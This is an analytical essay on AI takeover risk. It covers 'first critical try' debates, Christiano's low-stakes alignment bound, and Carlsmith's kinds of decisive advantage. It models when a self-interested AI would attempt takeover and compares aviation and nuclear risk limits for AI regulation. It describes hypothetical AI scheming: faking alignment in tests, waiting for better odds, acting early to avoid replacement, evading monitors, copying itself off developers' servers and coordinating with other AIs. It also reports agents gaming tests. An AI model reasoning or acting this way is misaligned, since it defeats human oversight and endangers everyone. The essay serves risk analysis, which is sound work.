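In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed with the original claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but not that people can learn nothing about it beforehand. Researchers can build small-scale examples of alignment failures and see which remedies work. He worried more about institutions, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it.

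Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, similarly argued that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and correct them. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith added that people sometimes get a hard thing right the first time. For example, they landed on the moon by first practising in settings where mistakes would do less harm.

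Yudkowsky's defenders reply that people could learn something and still not learn enough. France learned a great deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line as a result, but it still fell in 1940. Steven Byrnes, who largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, pointed out in the discussion of the 2026 post that Germany also had only one try at that invasion, and succeeded. Having only one try therefore doesn't make failure likely; the odds depend on how hard the task is and how much the real situation differs from the tests.

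Small satellites give a rough idea of how much earlier attempts can help. According to a former aerospace engineer in the same discussion, about half of the early "cubesats", many of them university projects, never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to about a fifth, partly because teams could buy parts that had already flown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, sees a huge difference between satellites and AI systems, because an AI, unlike a satellite, may recognise that it is being tested, behave well during the test and behave differently afterwards.

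In another online exchange, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose 24 things change between systems whose failures people can survive and a system whose failure would kill them. Earlier systems show signs of twelve of these changes, and researchers think of six more and test for them. The remaining six, which nobody foresaw, break a third of the researchers' safety methods, and everyone dies.

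That conclusion assumes that every method has to work. Suppose five methods each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the change. The chance that all five survive is only 13%, but the chance that at least one survives is 99.6%. One would be enough if the methods were monitors, any of which could raise the alarm and stop the AI. However, an AI that finds a way around one monitor may get around the others in the same way, so the true chance of at least one surviving would be lower.

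There may also be more than one critical try. Kokotajlo expects each generation of AI to help build the next, and every generation strong enough to take over would be another critical try. If each try has an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 56% with two tries and 87% with five. The tries would end once AI systems could reliably align their successors. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure on the current path at 80 or 90%, taking into account other problems such as competition between companies.

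Marks now takes a similar view, that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. The remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how large the reduction is. Kokotajlo suggests that developers can make a critical try less dangerous by running very realistic tests, so that it is less of a first try, or by adding enough monitoring and backup safeguards that a failure would be survivable.

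Some researchers had become more relaxed by early 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had recently left a job in AI safety, argued that developers can fail many times and still be all right, because new models cost too much and improve too smoothly for one to gain a sudden decisive lead. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he also called this alignment "on easy mode", because the models were not yet really superhuman.

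### When average behaviour is good enough

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano separates the problems that developers can fix as they go from those they can't. He calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. Only the AI's average behaviour over a long period matters, because developers can retrain it before its mistakes cause irreversible harm. When circumstances change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it with little harm overall.

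Christiano's formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with using a fully aligned AI, below a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is $1,000, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the permitted loss over a million decisions is $100 million, or $100 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions it is $1 billion, or $10 per decision. The average loss falls because the system keeps learning. Such a limit is guaranteed in theory only for simpler training problems, but Christiano expects something close to it for neural networks.

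If a single decision could end civilisation, ρ is the value of everything there is, and the formula allows the first decision alone to cause a loss larger than that, so the limit is of no use to developers. An AI that chooses harmfully once in a million decisions has an excellent average, but it makes a thousand harmful choices in a billion decisions. The resulting losses are repairable in a low-stakes setting, but in a high-stakes setting one of those choices could be a successful takeover.

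AI systems could still be dangerous when stakes are low. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that nothing big can change quickly, but where things could still get worse in thousands of small steps if people didn't understand what the AI systems were doing. A later commenter thinks current techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. If so, the remaining danger comes mostly from abrupt takeovers, which developers can't correct by retraining. Christiano sees a good chance, in the 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

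### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems first have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, safety depends on the systems choosing not to try. People may not notice that moment. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of advantage, which differ in whether many running AI systems count as many attempts or as one.

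| Type of advantage | What would disempower humanity | What many AI instances amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other agents | One attempt per agent, however many copies it runs |
| Coordination | A group of agents tries together | One joint attempt |
| Short-term correlation | Enough agents seek power separately within a short time | Many attempts that matter only if they nearly coincide |
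| Long-term correlation | Enough agents seek power separately over a long time | Many attempts that add up unless people reverse them |

Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same result in the world. A million copies that plan a takeover together therefore make one attempt. If two companies each have a model that could take over on its own, those are two agents. Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent any single agent from becoming able to take over alone, by improving defences and keeping power spread out. Christiano doubts that one system will suddenly overpower an unprepared world. He thinks that by the time an AI could do so with exotic new technology, earlier AI systems would have greatly advanced human research or found a simpler way to kill people.

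A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because people may need some AI systems to protect them from others. For example, defending a network against a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman defender. If the defenders joined the attacker, nobody would be left to stop them. Their joint attempt would fail if any necessary system refused to take part, so it resembles one attack with many steps more than many separate attacks. One safeguard is to keep the systems from communicating privately, though Carlsmith doubts that this would restrain highly superhuman ones.

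AI systems can make correlated attempts to take power without agreeing to do so. If their attempts are independent, however, reversing each one quickly can make a catastrophe much less likely. Suppose people use a hundred separate AI systems, each with a 1% chance of grabbing some power in any month, and humanity loses control if ten of them hold such power at once. If people reverse every grab by the end of the month, ten systems would have to act in the same month, and the chance of that in any given month is about one in 13 million. If people reverse nothing, there is a 71% chance that at least ten systems will have acted within a year.

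A shared trigger would remove much of this protection. Suppose a crisis such as a war happens in one month out of a hundred and makes all the systems act, while at other times none of them do. Each system still has a 1% chance of acting in a given month, but the monthly chance of losing control rises to 1%, about 130,000 times as high as before. Carlsmith notes that one AI's grab for power could be the trigger. Other systems might join it for a share of the gains, or act because they expect a crackdown if the first attempt fails.

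### Copies with the same motives

Copies of one model share their motives as well as their skills. If there is a 10% chance that training has produced a model that would ever try to take over, running more copies cannot raise the chance of a takeover above 10%.

However, the copies may not all act alike. They receive different instructions and choose their words partly at random, and in AISI's tests Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only nine of its 43 runs. Suppose that one copy in 10,000 acts on the tendency if the model has it, and that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. A million copies would then make about a hundred attempts, and at least one would almost certainly succeed. The overall chance of a takeover would be just under 10%. If each copy instead had an independent 10% chance of having the tendency, the chance of a takeover would be 39%.

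Because the copies share motives, catching one in an attempt also gives developers evidence about all the others, and they can withdraw the whole model. If they did so after the first failed attempt, before another copy acted, the chance of a takeover in this example would fall from 10% to 0.5%. They would need to recognise the failure as an attempt to take power, which may be difficult if it looks like an ordinary fault.

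Shared motives have the opposite effect when an attempt needs several different systems. Suppose five companies each have an AI system, and each system has a 10% chance of being willing to take over.

| What a takeover requires | Chance if the five systems' motives are independent | Chance if all five always have the same motives |
|---|---|---|
| At least one willing system | 41% | 10% |
| All five systems willing | 0.001% | 10% |

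If one AI system could take power alone, five different systems are more dangerous than five similar ones, because it is more likely that at least one would be willing to try. But variety is a strong protection if a takeover would need all five, because it is very unlikely that every one of them would be willing. Real systems are neither identical nor completely different, because companies train them on similar text with similar methods.

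Independent motives may also protect people less than the table suggests. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems with different aims to negotiate a plan that suits all of them and leaves humans out. A system that had no wish to take over on its own might then join if the others offered it enough.

### Waiting for better odds

Most of the calculations so far treat attempts as if they happened at random. An AI that understands its situation can choose when to try. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, F the value of failing and W the value of not trying. If it simply compares averages, it tries when p, its chance of success, satisfies:

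p × S + (1 − p) × F > W

If S is greater than F, this is the same as:

p > (W − F) / (S − F)

With S = 100, W = 30 and F = 0, the AI tries only if its chance of success, p, is above 30%. If people punish failure, so that F = −100, the minimum rises to 65%. Below that level, no copy makes an attempt, no matter how many are running. Above it, the first attempt will probably succeed. The chance of a catastrophe jumps from zero to at least 65% once p passes the minimum, which is a sharper threshold than a single attempt at random would give.

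Yudkowsky puts little trust in good behaviour by weak systems, because an AI that knows it can't win has a reason to behave well whatever its motives. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion. Punishment has the same drawback. It prevents attempts that are unlikely to succeed, which are the ones people are most likely to survive and learn from.

However, an AI may misjudge its odds. It can't rehearse a takeover of the real world, so its first serious attempt is a critical try for the AI as well. A commenter on the 2026 post argues that the first system to try may be unable to predict how people will react. If each of a hundred separate systems has an independent 1% chance of badly overestimating its prospects, there is a 63% chance that at least one acts too early. Bostrom and colleagues described the same problem among scientists, where the most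 optimistic person decides for everyone. The problem would be much weaker among copies of one system, which are likely to make the same errors.

Waiting may also hide an AI's motives better than its abilities. Developers keep training models to produce impressive results, and Christiano argues that this training selects against models that hold back. If so, people could tell roughly when a takeover might become feasible, even if no system had tried one, but they would not know whether the AI wanted power.

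### Trying early

An AI that expects its developers to replace it can't wait indefinitely to try to take power. Suppose an attempt would have a 1% chance of success this year, 10% next year, and 50%, 90% and 95% in the three years after that, with no further increase. Suppose also that the AI cares only about taking power itself, so being replaced is as bad for it as failing. If its chance of being replaced each year is h, it does better to wait another year when (1 − h) times its best chance of success from next year onward exceeds its chance now. The best time to try can be found by working backwards from the fifth year, when waiting no longer improves its chance.

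| Yearly chance of replacement | Best year to try | Chance of success in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fourth | 90% |
| 60% | Third | 50% |
| 85% | Second | 10% |
| 95% | First | 1% |

If an AI system has a 20% chance of being replaced, the first attempt to take power that people see will probably succeed. If the chance is 95%, the first attempt fails 99% of the time, and people get a warning while AI is still weak. Rapid replacement makes the danger arrive more gradually, if AI systems reason in this way.

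Whether AI systems would try to take power depends on what they want. An AI that expects its successor to have the same aims loses little by being replaced, and can leave the attempt to a stronger system. Kokotajlo's main worry is an AI that pretends to be aligned and makes sure that its successor shares its values. An AI that values its current position might not try at 1% odds either, because W would be higher than F. Kokotajlo suggests rewarding AI systems for cooperation, which raises W and makes attempts less attractive. As with punishment, the drawback is that people would see fewer early failures.

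Early failures help only if people respond to them. Suppose people carry on as before, and each new model also expects to be replaced soon. Attempts in the first three years then have a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. A fourth attempt with a 90% chance of succeeding raises that to 96%.

The wrong response could also make the danger harder to see. If a model tried to take over at poor odds, developers might retrain it until it stopped trying. The training might remove its aim of taking power, or it might teach the model to wait for better odds. The model would behave the same way in either case until it had a real opportunity. Tools that identify a model's aims from its internal workings could help developers tell which had happened, and Kokotajlo places much of the remaining hope in them.

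### After a failed takeover

A failed attempt would be reassuring if it led people to prevent all later ones. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 post disagreed about whether it would. Byrnes was very sceptical that a failure would lead to any lasting prevention. Another commenter thought an attempt that killed dozens might alarm people enough to act, but one that killed nobody probably would not.

People might not notice a failed attempt. If an AI released a disease that turned out to be harmless, people might not trace it back to the AI, which could then try something else. The AI might also have copied itself to computers its developers don't control, in which case withdrawing the original model would not stop the copies.

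A more hopeful commenter argued that catching an AI trying to take power would make the situation easier to manage, and guessed that AI systems would get between ten and a thousand tries. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, ten tries would give about a 10% chance of a takeover, and a thousand would make one almost certain.

The number of attempts AI systems can make depends on how often a failure permanently stops them. The earlier formula for intruders whom defenders may shut out for good, p / (p + d), also applies to AI takeover. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that it fails and ends all further attempts. If p is 1% and d is 50%, the chance that AI ever takes over is about 2%. If d is instead 1%, the chance is 50%.

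A series of minor failures could also make later attempts more dangerous. In one commenter's scenario, the first attempts are so clumsy that companies can hide them. Later ones get further, but companies treat them only as security problems. Decision-makers stop believing the warnings, while later AI systems learn from the records of what went wrong. If each failure doubles the next attempt's chance of success, starting from 1%, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the first seven attempts succeeds.

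There are reasons to doubt that people would respond well. Christiano thought in 2019 that humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and he became less confident after the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days after its own agents forced it to take a server offline. Those agents were looking for test answers, not power, so the case is weak evidence about how a company would react to an attempted takeover.

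A government will find it easier to order the shutdown of data centres if hospitals, food supplies and power grids can keep working without them. Preparing them to do so may also discourage an AI from trying to take power, because the outcome of an attempt becomes harder to predict.

Some takeover attempts would cause irreversible harm even if they failed. For example, an AI might release a disease that kills most people, then fail to take power because it cannot keep its own computers running. An attempt can therefore be more likely to cause a permanent catastrophe than to put an AI in power, and an AI that tries early, with poor odds of success, may still do irreparable harm.

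## Yearly limits on the risk of events that must never happen

Aircraft makers and nuclear engineers also deal with all-or-nothing disasters. Their regulators accept that such disasters can't be ruled out and set numerical targets for how rare they should be. That works because societies can recover from a crash or a meltdown and learn from it. A permanent AI takeover could happen only once, so a yearly limit on its probability would have to work without any chance to recover and learn.

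### One failure in a billion flight-hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour, and should not be expected to happen even once in the working life of all aircraft of that type.

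The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed system faults to cause one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

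IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. Assuming an average of two hours per flight, that is about 77 million flight-hours. If every aircraft were subject to one kind of catastrophic failure at exactly the limit, that failure would happen about once in 13 years. A hundred such kinds would together cause nearly eight disasters a year. IATA recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025 from all causes, so unless system faults caused nearly all of them, aircraft do better than the limit requires. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

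The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of catastrophe. With narrow exceptions, a single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that fault is. A manufacturer also can't rely on a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

### One damaged core in ten thousand reactor-years

When a company wants to change a licensed plant, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses benchmarks of one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can be protected. The NRC describes these as indicative values. In a policy paper, it called the core damage figure a subsidiary goal and said its safety goals are not meant to decide specific licensing cases.

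A change that adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage gets the easiest review, and the NRC does not normally consider one that adds more than one in 100,000. A hundred changes that each add just under one in a million would together add almost one in 10,000, the whole benchmark, so the guidance also explains how to track their cumulative effect.

According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 415 power reactors were operating in January 2026. The table applies the American figures to the whole world.

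| Limit | Yearly exposure worldwide | Average number of events a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophic aircraft failure | 77 million flight-hours | 0.08 | 13 years |
| A hundred kinds | 77 million flight-hours | 7.7 | 7 weeks |
| Core damage | 415 reactor-years | 0.04 | 24 years |
| Large early release | 415 reactor-years | 0.004 | 240 years |

If every reactor's risk were exactly at the core damage benchmark, the chance of at least one damaged core somewhere in the world within 50 years would be 87%. Doubling the number of reactors would double the expected number of damaged cores, even if every plant still met the benchmark.

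Power reactors have run for 20,551 reactor-years so far. At the benchmark rate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, that would mean about two damaged cores on average. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaged five. Three or more separate accidents would happen about a third of the time at the benchmark rate, so three accidents are not very surprising. Five or more independent core failures would happen only 6% of the time, but the three at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami caused them all.

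The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, shows that the benchmark partly reflects what engineers can demonstrate. In 1976 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In 1980 it proposed one in 10,000 for a large-scale fuel melt. The committee thought nobody could show a much lower rate with very high confidence, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and several failures at once. It therefore also limited how often a melt could lead to a large release, so that safety would not depend only on preventing melts.

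The NRC later studied a guideline of one large release per million reactor-years, but its staff concluded that they could not develop it as planned (NRC, 1998). The agency may again change how it uses such figures. Its proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is part of a wholesale revision of its regulations.

### How fast a risk has to fall

If a disaster has the same chance r of happening every year, the chance of getting through T years without one is:

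(1 − r)^T

With a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the chance that the event never happens is 99% over a century, 90% over a thousand years and 37% over ten thousand years. Sotos's model of biological attacks uses the same formula.

If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of the yearly chances:

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_T)

Here each r is the chance of disaster in that year, given that none has happened before. If every r is below 1, the product stays above some positive number forever when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite, and shrinks to zero when the sum grows without limit.

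The second half follows because 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r). The product is then at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit. For the first half, suppose the sum is finite. After enough years, the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of disaster in at least one of those remaining years can't exceed that sum, so the chance of surviving them all is more than one half. There are only finitely many earlier years, and each has some chance of survival, so the whole product is above zero.

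A yearly risk can shrink towards zero and still lead to catastrophe eventually. In the table, the yearly risk starts at 1% in every row.

| Risk in year n | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 99) | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/(n + 9)² | 91% | 90% | 90% |

The second row can be checked by hand. The yearly chances of survival are 99/100, 100/101, 101/102 and so on. Multiplying them cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves a 99/(99 + T) chance of surviving T years. In the first few years, the yearly risk is almost the same as in the third row. But its percentage decline slows over time, and the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

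A forecaster whose only evidence is a record of safe years arrives at the figures in the second row. If the forecaster's initial belief about the yearly risk is a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 99, the estimated risk after m safe years is 1/(100 + m), which gives exactly those figures. Confidence in lasting survival requires further evidence, for example that people are removing the danger or that the danger may not exist.

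The world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. If attempts at some disaster kept growing that fast, the yearly risk would decline only if the chance of success per attempt fell by more than a factor of 4.6 each year.

Over a limited time, the chance of catastrophe is roughly the sum of the yearly risks, so a short dangerous period can add as much risk as a long, safer one. Ten years at 1% a year and a thousand years at 0.01% a year both leave about a 90% chance of survival. People who expect one or a few critical tries at AI alignment are worried about a short dangerous period, and a constant rate over centuries is a poor guide to that.

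### The argument from ruin

Some people think no rate is acceptable when the loss would be total. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compared such risks to a gambler's ruin. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing, however good the later bets would have been. Someone who considers a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin reasonable, takes it and survives will have the same reason to take it again, and taking it often enough will almost certainly end in ruin.

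The average result of such a gamble can look excellent. Suppose a fortune has a 99% chance each year of growing by 10% and a 1% chance of vanishing. On average it grows by 8.9% a year, and after 300 years the average is about 130 billion times the starting amount. By then 95% of the players have nothing, and the average comes entirely from the enormous fortunes of the other 5%. An investor with small stakes in thousands of separate gamblers might do very well, but humanity can't spread its risk this way because it has only one civilisation.

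Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm of ruin as infinite, since it lasts forever. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit, so weighing harms against benefits no longer works. They also argue that evidence of ruin arrives too late to be of use, so whoever proposes an action should have to show with near certainty that it is safe.

They apply the rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be undone. They think harm from nuclear energy is limited and well enough understood to be treated differently, so their argument doesn't conflict with the NRC's benchmarks. But they apply the rule to genetically modified crops and call for severe limits on them.

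Treating ruin as infinitely harmful makes all risks of ruin equally bad. A one-in-a-billion chance and an even chance both have infinite expected harm, so a government can't use this method to show that cutting a risk from 10% to 1% is worthwhile. Comparing chances of survival avoids this problem and still gives ruin far more weight than an ordinary loss.

Doing nothing carries risks too. Suppose humanity faces a 0.02% yearly risk of ruin from natural causes, and a new technology would remove three-quarters of that risk while adding a 0.01% yearly risk of its own. The total would fall to 0.015%. Anyone who refused every action with some risk of ruin would reject the technology and be less safe.

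Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are small enough to ignore. They argue that natural variations have practically no chance of destroying the Earth, since it has survived them for more than three billion years. But ignoring some risks requires setting a limit on how small they must be. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only look back on a planet that had survived.

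The argument from ruin is strongest against limits that apply to one action at a time. If a company accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation with each new model and releases a hundred models, it has accepted a total risk of almost 1%. A limit on the total would prevent this without banning every model.

### Measuring the rate of something that has never happened

A limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. If no disaster has happened in T years, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 3/T. Even a perfect record over all 20,551 reactor-years would not have ruled out a core damage rate of one per 7,000 reactor-years. Ruling out a rate above one failure per billion flight-hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 39 years of flying by all the world's airliners.

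Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both systems, both fail about once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for causes that could disable several systems at once, such as fires, bird strikes, burst tyres and maintenance errors.

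The NRC warns that the calculation leaves out some sources of risk. For example, it has no method for calculating how the quality of a plant's management affects the chance of an accident. Such gaps matter most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has overlooked something and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

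These difficulties are worse for AI catastrophes. Three years without a takeover would be consistent with a yearly risk as high as 63%, even if AI systems had stayed the same. They have changed greatly, so the lack of a takeover by weak systems may be little evidence about strong ones. There are also no independent parts with well-known failure rates. The forecasts of rare chatbot answers described earlier depend on measuring how close a model comes to the behaviour, which is hard for a takeover.

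### Numerical limits for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether regulators could nevertheless set such limits for advanced AI. They distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a given amount of computing. A capability threshold applies once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself, as the FAA's figure does.

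They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would first choose an acceptable risk, then work out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded it. They think that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them. Risk is hard to estimate because there is little data from past incidents and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know their models while governments know more about possible attackers. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates when the limit is fixed. One remedy is to ask separate experts about separate stages of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a particular total. But this doesn't remove honest errors, and if each of five estimates is three times too low, their product is 243 times too low.

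Koessler and colleagues do not propose a numerical limit, and the limits used in other industries vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. For the risk to one person, many regulators use the same figure, one in a million a year.

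Since extinction would kill everyone, the one-in-a-million limit for individuals would also cap the yearly risk of extinction at one in a million. That cap is arguably too high because it ignores future generations. Some rules are stricter for larger disasters. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths, and a hundredfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability ten-thousandfold. The rule wasn't designed for extinction, but extending it to eight billion deaths would allow a yearly risk of about one in 60 billion trillion. No analysis could show that an AI system met that limit, so setting a limit would also require judging what people can verify, as it did for reactor cores.

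In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies based on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less on how likely that harm was. In its judgments of its 2026 models, described earlier, Anthropic distinguishes between well-resourced attackers and people with basic training, which accounts for the attackers' skill but not their number.

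The article on codes of practice in the EU's AI Act requires safety measures for the most powerful general-purpose models to take account of the severity and probability of the risks. Probability depends on how many people try, so this wording allows attempts to be counted. The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 training operations does not measure how often people will use a model after training.

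At best, a test of what a model can do measures p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% yearly chance of some attack and expects ten attempts a year. It can allow models that give each attempt a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If the number of attempts rises to a thousand, the yearly chance of at least one success becomes 63%, although the model would still pass the test. A capability threshold derived from a limit on risk therefore has to be revised whenever the number of attempts changes. The risk models of Murray and colleagues and of Anterola and colleagues can be used to revise it because they estimate yearly attempts explicitly.

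The unit used to state a limit matters just as much. A hundred million AI agents running all year would work 876 billion hours. At the aviation limit of one catastrophe per billion hours, they would cause 876 catastrophes a year. Reducing that to an expected one every 10,000 years would require a rate of about one per nine quadrillion agent-hours. A limit per agent-hour suits mistakes that agents make separately, but a limit per model makes more sense for a danger that all copies share, such as a hidden motive.

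Somebody also has to divide the total limit among the sources of risk. American regulators once limited each of three dangers of a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million. Koessler and colleagues conclude that a limit should be stricter when it covers a smaller share of the overall risk. If five AI companies each met a yearly limit of 0.1% on their own risk of a catastrophe, the world would face a yearly risk of about 0.5%. Koessler and colleagues also warn against letting a company treat its competitors' risks as part of the background risk, since each could then justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others.
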